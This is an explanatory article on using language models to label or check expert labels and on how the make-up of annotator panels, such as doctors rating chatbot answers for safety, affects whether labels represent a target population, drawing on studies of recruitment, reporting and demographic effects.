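# Language models as verifiers of expert labels, and whom annotator panels represent

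## Labels, annotator panels and models that check labels

A label is the category or score assigned to an item in a dataset, such as a topic for a news article or a grade for an essay. Developers use labels to train and test AI systems, and researchers in medicine, education and the social sciences count them to reach findings. When labels need judgement rather than just plain facts, projects often recruit people with professional training to assign them. Since about 2023, researchers have also given part of the work to large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A model can assign labels in place of trained people or check the labels they have already assigned. Whether to rely on the results depends on how closely the model's output matches those people's judgements and on whom those people represent.

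For example, a company might want to know which of its chatbot's answers to patients' questions are unsafe. It recruits 20 doctors, 16 from hospitals and 4 from community practice, to label each answer safe or unsafe. The doctors are annotators, or people who assign labels. The panel is the set of annotators whose labels a dataset contains, here all 20 doctors. The company uses the panel to learn how practising doctors in general would judge the answers, so practising doctors are its target population.

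*Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (Draelos, Afreen and colleagues, 2025) reports a real study much like this invented example. Fifteen licensed physicians rated 888 answers that four public chatbots gave to 222 questions, nearly all in late 2024. An answer counted as unsafe if acting on some part of it could harm the patient, and 5% to 13% of answers were unsafe, depending on the chatbot. Each question went to only one physician, so we can't tell from the data how often a second doctor would have disagreed. Twelve of the fifteen physicians list a hospital, a hospital system or a university as their affiliation, although the questions concerned primary care.

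In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 29,511 cases from OpenAI's test of AI health answers, in which physicians decided whether an answer met a stated criterion. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases, even though a typical case had only two raters. They mostly agreed about clearly good and clearly bad answers and disagreed about borderline ones.

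### From guidelines to a reference label

Labelling usually starts with written guidelines, which education researchers call a codebook. In *AI Annotation Orchestration*, Ahtisham, Zhou and colleagues (2025) wrote one for labelling what tutors do in online mathematics sessions. They read transcripts, drew up categories such as prompting and probing, and gave each category rules for what to include and exclude, with examples of near misses. Once the guidelines are written, annotators train on sample items and discuss the ones they label differently, which often leads to changes in the guidelines. In *To Err Is Human; To Annotate, SILICON?*, Cheng, Mayya and Sedoc (2024) found in six tasks from management research that repeatedly refining the guidelines raised agreement between models and human labels by 0.1 to 0.5 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

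After training, the annotators label the real items independently. Jamil and Schmitt (2026), in *TAF-MED*, tested whether chatbots hold firm when a user with a serious condition says they plan to treat it without a doctor. Their guidelines counted an answer as unsafe if it recommended or confirmed a drug, gave a dose, offered a usable substitute or helped the user obtain the medicine. A warning in the same answer did not change the label. Two physicians each labelled the same 400 conversations, in different random orders and without knowing which chatbot had written an answer or how a model had labelled it. When they disagreed, they returned to the decision rules and agreed on a label together, which researchers call adjudication.

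Other projects take a vote. *SAFE-Teen* (2026), a test of chatbots in conversations with adolescents about mental health, used the category that at least two of three clinicians had chosen. Either way, the result is the reference label, which researchers treat as correct when they score other annotators or a model. A vote is quick and easy to repeat, but it hides how close the panel came to the opposite answer. In the company's panel, 11 doctors against 9 produce the same label as 20 against 0, and the 4 community doctors can be part of a majority only if at least 7 hospital doctors agree with them. Few projects have even 20 annotators with medical training. *CQA-Eval* (2025) recruited six to rate answers to clinical questions, more than comparable studies had used.

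Careful labels still contain error. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, treat labelling as a form of measurement and split each label into parts:

observed label = true label + difficulty of the item + leaning of the annotator + circumstances of the moment

Recruiting more doctors averages out random mistakes, such as a slip at the end of a long shift. It averages out consistent differences in strictness only if the panel includes both stricter and more lenient doctors, and it doesn't help when an answer misleads every doctor who reads it. If hospital doctors tend to be more lenient than community doctors, adding another 16 hospital doctors makes the panel's result steadier but less representative.

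### Labels that apply a rule and labels that record opinions

The equation assumes that every answer has one true label. That is reasonable for some tasks, but others allow several defensible views, and no fact decides between them. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, argue that a project should decide in advance whether it wants a prescriptive or a descriptive dataset. In prescriptive labelling, the guidelines set out one view and annotators apply it, whatever they personally think. For example, the company could tell its doctors to mark as unsafe any answer that gives a dose for a prescription drug. In descriptive labelling, the project asks annotators for their own views, so the dataset works like a detailed opinion survey. The company could instead ask its doctors whether they would be content for a patient of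 theirs to follow the answer.

The instructions annotators receive can greatly change how much they agree. Röttger and colleagues randomly assigned 60 annotators to three groups of 20, and each group labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. Agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.20 among annotators asked "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" and 0.78 among those given detailed guidelines. The third group received only the prescriptive question and a short definition of hate speech, and its kappa was 0.15, so annotators given a short definition agreed about as little as those asked for their opinion. Doctors may agree more because they share professional training. Even so, a company that sends its panel a one-line definition of "unsafe" may well be collecting personal opinions when it believes the panel is applying a rule.

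Panel make-up matters most directly for descriptive labels, which are a sample of opinion. A panel with 16 hospital doctors out of 20 mainly records what hospital doctors think. More careful instructions cannot fix this, because the doctors have not made a mistake. Röttger and colleagues estimate that getting a representative spread of views on each item takes dozens or even hundreds of annotators from the population in question, far more than most datasets have.

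With a prescriptive label, by contrast, any annotator who understands the rule should give the same answer. Disagreement then means that somebody misapplied the guidelines or that the guidelines were unclear, and a panel of hospital doctors could in principle do the job well. The panel's make-up still matters, because no set of guidelines covers every case and annotators use their own judgement for the rest. Röttger and colleagues therefore recommend a varied panel even for prescriptive work. The people who write the rule also choose whose view it contains.

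Many expert labels mix the two approaches. Draelos and colleagues asked their physicians to compare each answer with what a board-certified physician in the relevant specialty would write. That is a rule, but a physician can apply it only by using her own idea of good practice.

### Tagger, verifier and judge

A language model can do three jobs related to such labels. As a tagger, it reads the guidelines and an item and assigns a label. As a verifier, it decides whether an existing label is right. As a judge, it scores another model's output, for example to rank a new chatbot against its rivals. The jobs overlap in the company's case because the items are a model's output, but the results are used differently, since a tagger's label becomes part of the dataset and a judge's score is used to evaluate the chatbot.

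Terminology in the literature is loose. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, note that judging is strictly a special case of annotating, but use "judge" for both because the word has caught on. Imran and Zaman (2025), in *OLAF*, a framework for labelling in software engineering research, distinguish the model's roles because people do different work in each. When a model labels everything alone, an unannounced change to the model can alter the labels without anyone noticing. A verifier flags doubtful labels for people to review, so the main danger is that its bias determines which labels they recheck.

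*Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026) used a model as a verifier in this way for two datasets that pair English sentences with logical formulas. Given a sentence and its existing formula, the model answered yes, no or unsure to whether the formula was correct, and proposed a correction if the answer was no. People could then focus on the pairs most likely to be wrong. In the tutoring study by Ahtisham and colleagues, the verifier was given a first model's label and reasons, and either kept the label or changed it.

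People can also verify labels assigned by models. In *DOCKET* (2026), a benchmark built on public comments about proposed US regulations, models assigned all the labels and one of the researchers checked a sample. The researcher agreed with the label on 97 of the 102 items they could decide. However, they saw each label before judging it, and accepting a plausible label is easier than choosing the same one unprompted. There would probably have been more disagreement if the researcher had labelled the items without seeing the models' answers.

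Models used as judges now come close to clinicians' reference labels in some tests. Jamil and Schmitt's automated judge, an older OpenAI model, GPT-4o, matched the physicians' adjudicated labels 94.3% of the time. In *SAFE-Teen*, Anthropic's Sonnet 5.5 matched the clinicians' majority on 91% of 612 cases and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol on 89%. Agreement beyond chance was more modest there, with a Krippendorff's alpha (a measure similar to kappa) of 0.63 for Sonnet 5.5 and 0.52 for GPT-6.1 Sol.

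The enthusiasm for models as taggers owes much to *ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks* (Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli, 2023). The study gave ChatGPT and crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, the same instructions for labelling tweets and news articles. ChatGPT was about 25 percentage points more accurate on average and cost about a thirtieth as much. But the study treated the labels of trained political science students as correct, and measured accuracy only on texts where two students agreed. When experts' labels define the right answer, a comparison can show how close a model comes to the experts but not whether it does better, however strong the model is. ChatGPT's labels matched between runs more often than the students' labels matched each other (at least 91% against 79%), but a model can repeat a mistake consistently.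 Crowd workers are also a lower standard of comparison than experts. Cheng and colleagues found that experts agreed with one another more than crowd workers did, by 0.1 to 0.4 on a scale like kappa.

### The model, the panel and the population

Suppose the company's model matches its panel closely. The company still has to ask how closely the panel matches the profession. Two gaps separate the model from the target population, and they add up:

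model result − population result = (model result − panel result) + (panel result − population result)

A "result" here can be any figure computable for all three, such as the share of answers labeled unsafe. The identity holds because the panel's result is added once and subtracted once, and so cancels. It shows what a comparison with the panel leaves out.

In an invented example, hospital doctors would on average call 10% of the answers unsafe, community doctors would call 20% unsafe, and half of all practising doctors work in the community. The profession's average is then 15%, but the panel's is only 12% because hospital doctors fill four fifths of its seats. A model that labels 11% of the answers unsafe is 1 point below the panel's average and 4 points below the profession's. Another model that labels 15% unsafe is 3 points above the panel's average but matches the profession's. A company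 that chooses the model closest to its panel would choose the first, although the second better matches the profession.

Survey researchers have long used a similar division. *balance* (2023), which introduces software for correcting biased samples, describes a survey's total error as measurement error plus representation error, which arises when respondents differ from the target population. Cheng and colleagues make a related distinction, for labels that have a right answer, between a model's agreement with the human reference and its agreement with the truth. They warn that a model can agree more with the reference without agreeing more with the truth, which nobody can observe directly. For a prescriptive label, the correct application of the rule replaces the population's result in the identity, and the panel's result can differ from it in the same way.

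Studies usually report the gap between the model and the panel, but that gap depends on who sits on the panel. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, Afrasyab (2026) deleted part of the patient's last message from medical conversations and tested whether chatbots handled the missing information appropriately. On a sample of 50 answers, four model judges credited between 66% and 84%. One independent clinician credited 52% and another credited 70%. All four judges were more lenient than the first clinician, but one was slightly stricter than the second. The sample is small, but the two clinicians differed by 18 percentage points, as much as the most and least lenient models did.

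The gap between an annotator panel and the population it is meant to represent is often unmeasured, because few projects collect labels from a proper sample of that population. In *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift*, Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues (2024) argue that labels poorly represent the views of the people a system affects. Crowd workers in the United States are younger and more often white than the general population, only a few annotators see each item, and a majority vote then discards the minority's answers.

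Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, simulated how an unbalanced annotator panel affects a classifier. In their simulated population, half the people readily saw offensive language in tweets and half did not. They trained classifiers on labels from panels in which the less sensitive type outnumbered the other by two or three to one. The more the two types differed, the further the classifiers' estimates of how many people would find a tweet offensive were from the true share. Copying the labels of the under-represented type until the panel matched the population, a simple form of weighting, largely corrected this for offensive language, but the results were less clear for hate speech, which was rarer. Because the annotators were simulated, we can infer little about the size of the effect among doctors. A standard accuracy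 score barely differed between the classifiers from balanced and unbalanced panels, which should worry the company.

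## Choosing a panel, and how panels differ from the people they stand for

A company can narrow the gap between its panel and its target population before anyone assigns a label. It has to decide whom the panel should represent, work out which of those people's traits could affect the labels, recruit with those traits in mind, and record who took part. Judging by published papers, many projects seem to skip at least the last step.

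### Naming the population and its traits

A useful definition of the target population lets someone tell whether any particular person belongs to it. "Practising doctors" is too loose. The company has to decide whether it means doctors in one country or several, and whether to include trainees or pathologists who rarely meet patients. The purpose of the labels usually settles such questions. If the chatbot will serve people in Britain who would otherwise ask a family doctor, the judgement of British family doctors matters most.

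Some tasks require annotators with local knowledge. *GENDIS* (Koch, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) examines which YouTube comments from India, Kenya and Nigeria refer to gender, and whether they do so negatively, positively or neutrally. The comments mix English with languages such as Hindi, Swahili, Igbo and Nigerian Pidgin, and a phrase like "big boy" can be praise or plain description. A fluent English speaker from elsewhere could read many of the words and still miss the meaning, so the researchers recruited three annotators for each country who knew its languages, culture and social media.

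The next step is to list the traits that could change a label. For doctors, these include specialty, workplace, country, seniority, age, sex and ethnicity. Country could matter because health systems differ in which drugs need a prescription and how soon a patient can see a specialist. Seniority could matter because a more senior doctor has seen more treatments go wrong. Finding out whether these traits do change labels requires data.

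The list of traits has to be short because the number of combinations grows quickly. Two workplaces, two sexes and three levels of seniority make 12 combinations, so a panel of 20 would average fewer than two doctors for each. Adding four regions makes 48 combinations. The company can realistically set target numbers for one or two traits, preferably those it expects to matter most, and record the rest.

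### How recruitment selects people

Recruiting experts has become more important as projects rely less on crowd workers. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) examined how papers in natural language processing (NLP), the study of software that handles human language, describe their annotators. Crowd workers did 47% of the annotation tasks in papers from 2018 to 2021 and 25% in papers from 2022 to 2025. The share done by other specified groups, such as students, experts, hired assistants and colleagues, rose from 32% to 53%. The papers' authors did another tenth of the later tasks themselves.

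The easiest way to find experts is to ask people you already know. Koch and colleagues recruited through professional networks, which makes sense when the job needs local knowledge and a lot of trust. But professional contacts tend to share employers and training. If the company's medical adviser works in a hospital and invites former colleagues, a panel of 20 could easily include 16 hospital doctors without anyone intending it.

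Online platforms reach further but also limit who can take part. In *MedConceal*, Han, Chan and colleagues (2026) tested how well chatbots and clinicians draw out worries that a simulated patient is hiding. They hired 159 people through Prolific, a website where researchers pay people to take part in studies. Participants had to be fluent in English and have one of 26 job roles in their Prolific profile. Most of the roles were medical specialties, but the list also included genetic counsellors and podiatrists. Doctors who had never signed up to Prolific could not take part, and those who do sign up probably differ from those who don't, for instance in age, income or interest in technology.

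Pay also affects who agrees to join a panel. Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *The MedPerturb Dataset*, paid $60 an hour for judgements about patients' care. That is good money for a medical student but may not be enough to draw a senior specialist away from a clinic. A company that offers everyone the same rate can expect junior doctors to make up a larger share of its panel than of the profession.

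The way annotators are paid can also change their work. In *ELAIPBENCH* (Dai, Hu and colleagues, 2025), 20 annotators wrote and checked difficult questions about AI research papers. Writers earned 30 yuan per question, plus a bonus of 60 yuan if a colleague got the answer wrong, or 30 if the colleague answered correctly but took more than 20 minutes. This is a sensible way to get hard questions, but a similar scheme for safety labels would be risky, since paying doctors for each unsafe answer they find would probably make them stricter.

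Many projects add an entry test. *Xpertbench* (2026), a set of professional tasks for AI systems from ByteDance's research team, required its experts to pass an examination in their field and then complete a trial task under the project's instructions. At least one senior annotator reviewed each trial, and the project dropped people whose work was weak or inconsistent. Such a test helps with prescriptive labels because it removes people who can't apply the rule, but it can do harm when the labels are descriptive. If the company rejects every doctor whose trial labels differ from those of its senior reviewer, the remaining doctors will agree with each other partly because the company removed those who disagreed.

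### Why a larger panel can have the same bias

*Xpertbench* drew on more than 1,000 experts, far more than most projects can afford. It recruited them through direct registration, referrals from other experts and outside suppliers. About 61% had ties to China's leading research universities or to elite specialist ones, and more than 200 came from well-known institutions abroad. Every expert had at least three years of practical experience, and the group held 183 legal qualifications and 163 medical licences. These credentials reflect the upper end of each profession. A teacher at an ordinary rural school might set different tasks and expect different things of a good answer. The project limited each expert to three tasks, which keeps a few prolific people from dominating but doesn't add the kinds of people its recruitment missed.

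The company's example shows why numbers don't help. Its panel's average falls below the profession's because hospital doctors, the more lenient group, hold too many of the seats. The size of the gap is:

(hospital share of panel − hospital share of profession) × (hospital doctors' rate − community doctors' rate) = (0.8 − 0.5) × (10% − 20%) = −3 percentage points

The number of doctors doesn't appear in the calculation. Increasing the panel from 20 to 1,000 reduces chance variation between doctors to about a seventh, but if 800 of the 1,000 work in hospitals, the panel's average will still be about 3 points too low. The larger panel may mislead people more, because its narrow margin of error makes the wrong figure look reliable. Referrals can make the imbalance worse if doctors recommend people who work where they do.

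### What papers report about their annotators

Readers can judge a panel's make-up only if the paper describes it. Kunilovskaya and colleagues searched the main NLP conferences and one journal for papers likely to involve human annotation, and found 1,603 papers with 2,667 annotation tasks. They used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to extract the details of each task. On 41 papers that people had also coded, the model's labels matched the final human labels about as well as two people's labels matched each other (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.61 against 0.59).

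Most papers said something about where the annotators came from (90% of tasks), their expertise (87%) and how many items they labelled (86%). Far fewer released usable guidelines (34%) or mentioned the annotators' language proficiency (24%) or training (19%). Personal traits were rarer still, although reporting has improved:

| Trait | Tasks reporting it, 2018–2021 | Tasks reporting it, 2022–2025 |
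|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.8% | 7.3% |
| Gender | 1.0% | 8.3% |
| Country of origin | 0.5% | 2.9% |
| Country of residence | 11.9% | 14.7% |
| Education | 22.2% | 47.0% |

Reporting of education rose partly because the model was instructed to count education as reported whenever a paper described its annotators as experts, and papers increasingly used experts. The figures for age and gender are more trustworthy, since the model and the human coders rarely disagreed about them. All the rates may be somewhat too high for NLP as a whole, because the search favoured papers that emphasised their human annotation.

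Reporting was worse when people evaluated a model's output than when they built a dataset. This is a problem for anyone in the company's position, because a claim that a chatbot is safe may depend entirely on such an evaluation. In 2022 the field's main professional body introduced a checklist for authors that includes questions about their annotators. Kunilovskaya and colleagues found no clear jump in reporting afterwards. Reporting had already been improving, and it improved more slowly after the checklist was introduced.

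The papers behind the best-known tests of AI systems also often say little about their annotators. *Social Bias in Popular Question-Answering Benchmarks* (Kraft, Simon and Schimmler, 2025) reviewed the papers for 30 widely used sets of questions. Of the 29 that involved human annotators, 17 gave no demographic information, and none reported age, gender or ethnicity. Half of the 30 had hired workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Where papers named the annotators' country, it was always the United States, Canada or North America in general. When a paper doesn't describe its panel, readers can't check whether the panel was balanced. It may have been, and the researchers may have collected demographic information without publishing it.

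A full description of a panel can be short. Kunilovskaya and colleagues cite as a good example a 2023 study of online attacks, which described its annotators in a couple of paragraphs. The study's researchers hired 14 annotators through the freelance platform Upwork and stated how they had screened and trained them. Eleven were Indonesian, two were Malaysian, and one gave no nationality. Ten were women, eight were aged 18 to 29, and six were in their thirties. The researchers also reported the annotators' languages and how many people had labelled each comment.

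### Who the "clinicians" and "experts" are

Even when a paper describes its panel, the summary may use a word that suggests different people. Gourabathina and colleagues compared the decisions of "clinicians" and language models on 800 descriptions of patients, and had altered the tone, format or patient's gender in some of them. The clinicians were 36 students at US medical schools, aged 24 to 29, and 58% were men. Nearly a third were in their first two years, which US students usually spend mostly in the classroom. In one part of the study, these students were much more likely than four language models to recommend that patients manage at home. This shows that the models were more cautious than medical students, but not that they are more cautious than doctors. Gourabathina and colleagues acknowledge that being early in their training may have affected the annotators' decisions, and that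 younger people's familiarity with AI may affect how they read text written by a model.

The term "expert" can be just as broad. In *Generating Clinical Vignettes that Preserve Cognitive Formulations* (Oren, Hertz-Palmor and colleagues, 2026), models wrote short case descriptions of patients with post-traumatic stress disorder, and two "clinical experts" rated a sample of 330. Both were doctors still training for general practice, though readers of a paper about trauma are likely to picture psychiatrists or clinical psychologists. They may well have been suited to the task, since they had learned to read the kind of psychological analysis the study used and practised on six cases first. The study also recruited 100 licensed practitioners, who judged, among other things, whether a person had written each description. The term "licensed practitioner" could cover either a psychiatrist or a nurse.

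Dai and colleagues describe their 20 annotators as holding at least a master's degree in computer science, but their appendix lists eight who were still studying for one. All 20 had published research on AI, which arguably matters more for questions about AI papers. The paper's 48% figure for human accuracy comes from the six annotators assigned to answer the questions, with a bonus for speed. It fairly reflects how those six did under those rules, but it is weak evidence about AI researchers in general.

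### Comparing a panel with its profession

Sixteen of those 20 annotators were men. AI research is mostly male, so the panel may be closer to the field than an even split would be. One could check by comparing the panel, one trait at a time, with official figures for the same profession in the same country. This is fairly easy for a panel of doctors from one country, because medical regulators in many countries publish counts of registered doctors by age, sex and specialty.

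The panel in *MedConceal* is harder to compare with a population, although Han and colleagues describe it more fully than most. The participants for whom details were available lived in 23 countries, with the most in Egypt (24%), followed by the United Kingdom (20%) and the United States (12%). The paper gives age, sex and specialty only for the panel as a whole, so readers can't compare the British participants, who numbered only about 22, with British doctors. The overall figures don't correspond to any country's workforce, and it is unclear which population they should match.

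The participants were probably less experienced than doctors in general. Their average age was 31, and about 72% had worked in their current role for five years or less. As a rough comparison, if doctors practised for 40 years and the same number started every year, only one in eight would be in their first five years. A growing profession has more young doctors than that, and some older doctors have recently changed roles, but neither is likely to explain a figure of 72%. Of the 113 participants whose sex was recorded, 68% were male. Han and colleagues found that the human participants were better than the AI systems at addressing a patient's main worry. That result applies to doctors early in their careers, and more experienced ones might do better or worse.

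The paper also makes it possible to compare the doctors with the patients they were given. Han and colleagues assigned each of their 300 cases to the specialty that fitted it best, and most of the common specialties were scarce on the panel:

| Specialty | Share of cases | Share of panel |
|---|---|---|
| Gastroenterology | 13.3% | 0% |
| Family medicine or general practice | 9.7% | 15.0% |
| Dermatology | 9.3% | 1.8% |
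| Cardiology | 7.3% | 0.9% |
| Psychiatry | 6.7% | 1.8% |
| Emergency medicine | 5.0% | 10.6% |
| General doctor without a specialty | 0% | 41.6% |

The mismatch may do little harm in this study, because Han and colleagues chose common conditions so that participants wouldn't need rare knowledge, and they were testing communication more than diagnosis. It would matter more if the company used the same panel to decide whether a chatbot's advice about heart drugs was safe, since only one of the participants with a recorded role was a cardiologist.

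### Rare expertise and the limits of disclosure

Some questions need a panel with specific knowledge rather than one that mirrors the profession. Most doctors could not reliably judge an answer about a rare blood disorder. For prescriptive labels on such questions, three haematologists who know the disorder are better than 50 doctors who match the workforce in every trait. Koch and colleagues faced a similar constraint, since each of their annotators had to understand a country's slang and mixture of languages. The target population in these cases is the small group of people qualified to judge, and the company should say so. It would still help to recruit haematologists from different hospitals, because colleagues from one department may have learned the same habits.

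Small panels also make it harder to publish details about members without identifying them. Gourabathina and colleagues released a file listing each medical student's age, gender, race, Hispanic or Latino background and year of study. Six ages, two genders and four years of study already make 48 possible combinations for 36 students, so many students probably have a combination that no one else shares. The main dataset gives a student identifier and response time for each answer. A classmate who recognised someone in the first file might be able to look up that student's answers. The researchers replaced names with codes, and their terms of use forbid attempts to identify anyone, but someone could ignore those terms.

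Publishing only totals, as Han and colleagues did, protects participants better but hides how traits combine. A reader might learn that four of the company's doctors work in the community and that four are over 55, without knowing whether they are the same four people. That can matter if someone later wants to correct the panel's make-up by weighting. Kunilovskaya and colleagues, who want papers to report much more, also warn against collecting sensitive details that a task doesn't need. For the company, a small table of workplace by broad age band would probably be enough. Also publishing each doctor's specialty, ethnicity and city would effectively identify them.

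## Finding out how far annotators' backgrounds change the labels

The company's panel has too many hospital doctors, but that distorts the results only if hospital and community doctors judge answers differently. If both groups had called 15% of the answers unsafe, instead of 10% and 20%, the panel's average would have matched the profession's, whatever its mix of doctors. The company can count the hospital doctors from its records, but to learn whether they judge differently from community doctors, it has to collect labels from enough of both.

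### Separating the effects of item, person and group

The two groups need to label the same answers, ideally with every doctor labelling every answer. If community doctors labelled answers about heart drugs and hospital doctors labelled answers about colds, the community doctors might mark a higher share as unsafe only because their topic was riskier. With one doctor per question, as in the study by Draelos and colleagues, researchers can't tell a strict doctor from one who happened to receive dangerous answers.

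Even then, one or two unusually strict people can make a whole group look strict. Researchers deal with this by fitting a multilevel model, a kind of regression that gives each item and each person a term of their own:

label = overall average + item + person + group + remaining variation

The item term measures how unsafe an answer seems to doctors in general, and the person term measures how strict a doctor is compared with others in the same group. The group term is the average difference between hospital and community doctors, which is what the company wants to know. Researchers can also let the group difference vary between items, in case the groups disagree only about some topics.

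Leaving out the person term makes a result look much more certain than it is. Suppose all 20 doctors label the same 400 answers, and that within each group the share of answers a doctor calls unsafe varies with a standard deviation of 8 percentage points. The standard error of the difference between 16 hospital doctors and 4 community doctors is then:

8 × √(1/16 + 1/4) ≈ 4.5 percentage points

An analysis that treated the 8,000 labels as independent would underestimate the standard error, putting it at about 1.1 points. The true difference of 10 points is only a little over twice the correct standard error, so a study with this panel could easily fail to detect it. Labelling more answers would hardly help, because most of the uncertainty comes from having only four community doctors. A panel of the same size with ten doctors from each group would reduce the standard error to 3.6 points.

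### Differences between groups in the general population

Most of the large studies studied members of the public. In *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?*, Pei and Jurgens (2023) introduced POPQUORN, a dataset of 45,000 annotations from 1,484 people. They recruited participants through Prolific, using samples that matched the US population on sex, age and race. Participants did one of four tasks: rating how offensive Reddit comments were, finding answers to questions in a passage, rewriting work emails to sound more polite, or rating the politeness of emails. In the offensiveness task, 262 people rated 50 comments each, and in the politeness-rating task, 506 people rated 50 emails each, both on a scale from 1 to 5.

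| Comparison | Difference in offensiveness rating | Difference in politeness rating |
|---|---|---|
| Black and Asian annotators | +0.18 | +0.19 |
| White and Asian annotators | −0.10 | +0.06 |
| Women and men | −0.02 (not significant) | −0.04 |
| Ages 60–64 and 18–25 | +0.31 | +0.25 |
| Graduate degree and high school | +0.05 (not significant) | −0.14 |

A plus sign means that the group named first gave higher ratings, so Black annotators rated the same comments about 0.29 points more offensive than White annotators, on a scale that spans 4 points. Background also made a difference in the reading task, where the questions had right answers. People with a graduate degree scored about 6 points out of 100 higher than people who had only finished high school.

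These estimates are less certain than they look. The regressions have a term for each item but none for each person, so they treat one person's 50 ratings as if 50 people had given them. A sample of 262 people that mirrors the US population contains roughly 35 Black and 15 Asian annotators. If people's average ratings within a group have a standard deviation of half a point, which is plausible given how little these annotators agreed, the difference between two groups of that size has a standard error of about 0.15, whereas Pei and Jurgens report 0.045. With a standard error of 0.15, the difference of 0.18 in offensiveness ratings could easily be chance.

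They also compared each racial group's average ratings with the comments' scores in an earlier dataset. The correlation was 0.66 for White annotators and about 0.4 for Black and Asian annotators, so they infer that the earlier annotators were probably mostly White. However, a comment in POPQUORN had about six ratings from White annotators and only about one from a Black annotator. An average of six ratings varies much less by chance than a single rating does. By the usual formula for the effect of averaging, a correlation of 0.66 for six raters would fall to about 0.42 for one rater with exactly the same views. The difference in the number of raters could therefore explain nearly all of the gap.

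The DICES data on chatbot safety come from a stronger design. In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) had 123 people in the United States each rate the same 350 conversations, in which users had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. They aimed for equal numbers in 12 groups, defined by three age bands and four racial or ethnic groups. They removed 19 raters for poor work, such as finishing suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. The remaining 104 included 25 White, 23 Black, 22 Latino and 21 Asian raters. Each rater answered 16 questions about each conversation, and a single "yes" made that rater's overall rating unsafe. About a third of the 36,400 overall ratings were unsafe.

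Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023), in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, combined these ratings with others from the United States and India. They fitted multilevel models, with terms for each person and each conversation, to the ratings that 252 people gave to 1,340 conversations. After adjustment for other traits, race alone made no clear difference for most groups, and neither did gender, but combinations of the two mattered more. East Asian women had about half the odds of White men of calling a conversation unsafe, while South Asian women were less likely than White raters to call one safe. The evidence on age is hard to use because, according to the paper's text, older raters gave fewer safe ratings, but according to a figure caption, they gave fewer unsafe ones. Some groups were also very small, and the finding that Indigenous raters were especially sensitive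 to harmful content is based on ten people.

A small average difference can hide a large one on particular items. In one DICES conversation, the user proposed looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully said it would wait. Of the 23 Black raters, 70% called this unsafe, compared with 36% of the 25 White raters. Homan and colleagues suggest that the history of racist violence against Black Americans explains the difference. They chose the example to illustrate their point, and among 350 conversations a few would show wide gaps by chance. But this conversation has an obvious connection to race, which most of the others lack. A company that compares only overall rates could miss a disagreement between its doctors about a particular topic, such as sleeping pills.

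Both datasets also contain more hard cases than everyday use would produce. Pei and Jurgens favoured borderline comments because they expected background to matter most there, and the DICES users were trying to provoke bad answers from the chatbot. Annotator groups would probably differ less on a random sample of a chatbot's answers, many of which nobody would dispute.

When groups do differ, a majority vote can favour the larger one. *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets* (Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz, 2021) measured how well each person's labels matched the majority's in a dataset where 1,481 people had judged whether texts were positive or negative, with about four labels per text. Average agreement (kappa) was 0.42 for White annotators and 0.37 for Black annotators, a statistically significant difference. There was no significant difference between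 men and women or between liberals, moderates and conservatives.

Agreement with the majority varied far more between individuals than between racial groups. Within each group, kappa had a standard deviation of about 0.26. If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen Black annotator would have a higher kappa than a randomly chosen White annotator about 45% of the time. About a third of all annotators agreed very little with the majority, so the majority vote left out many people's views for reasons other than race.

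### Why a group difference predicts individuals poorly

In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) found that knowing a person's background did not help to predict that person's labels, although one might expect it to if background affects labels. The title refers to the mistake of inferring an individual's behavior from the group average. The researchers used about 112,000 labels from 5,002 people in the United States who judged whether online comments were toxic. Their basic model learned from each person's own labels. A second version also had a component for each gender, age, education or sexual orientation group, and a third had the same components but with people shuffled into groups at random.

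The real groups gave no significant improvement over the basic model or the shuffled groups. For women, the three versions scored 62.2, 62.3 and 62.4 out of 100 on a measure that gives equal weight to toxic and non-toxic comments. All three had already learned from each person's own labels, about 22 per person on average, so the experiment shows only that group membership adds little once a model has learned how someone labels. It does not show how useful a trait is for predicting the labels of someone the model has not learned from.

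In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) directly tested predictions for annotators the model had not seen in training. They combined five datasets with 2,614 annotators and about 147,000 labels, including the DICES conversations and both sets of POPQUORN ratings. They trained Llama 3 8B, a small language model from Meta, to predict individual labels from four kinds of input: the text alone; the text with the annotator's age, gender, race and education; the text with an identifying number for the annotator; or all of these.

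When the model had already seen other labels from the same people, adding their traits improved its predictions somewhat. Adding each person's identifying number improved them much more, and adding traits as well made no substantial difference. When the model had to predict the labels of people it had never seen, traits made almost no difference. The researchers explain this by noting that traits helped mainly with annotators whose combination of age, gender, race and education was unique in the data, and gave no consistent benefit for people with a common combination. The model seems to have used the rare combinations to identify individuals.

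This fits with the differences that Pei and Jurgens found, even though some of the data are the same. The company's invented figures, with unsafe rates of 10% for hospital doctors, 20% for community doctors and 15% for the whole profession, show how both results can hold. Someone guessing a doctor's label for a typical answer, without knowing where the doctor works, does best to guess "safe", which is right 85% of the time. Knowing the workplace doesn't change the best guess, since even community doctors call 80% of answers safe. Accuracy across the whole profession therefore stays at 85%, and workplace explains only about 2% of the variation in labels. Yet a panel of only hospital doctors would report an unsafe rate of 10% instead of 15%.

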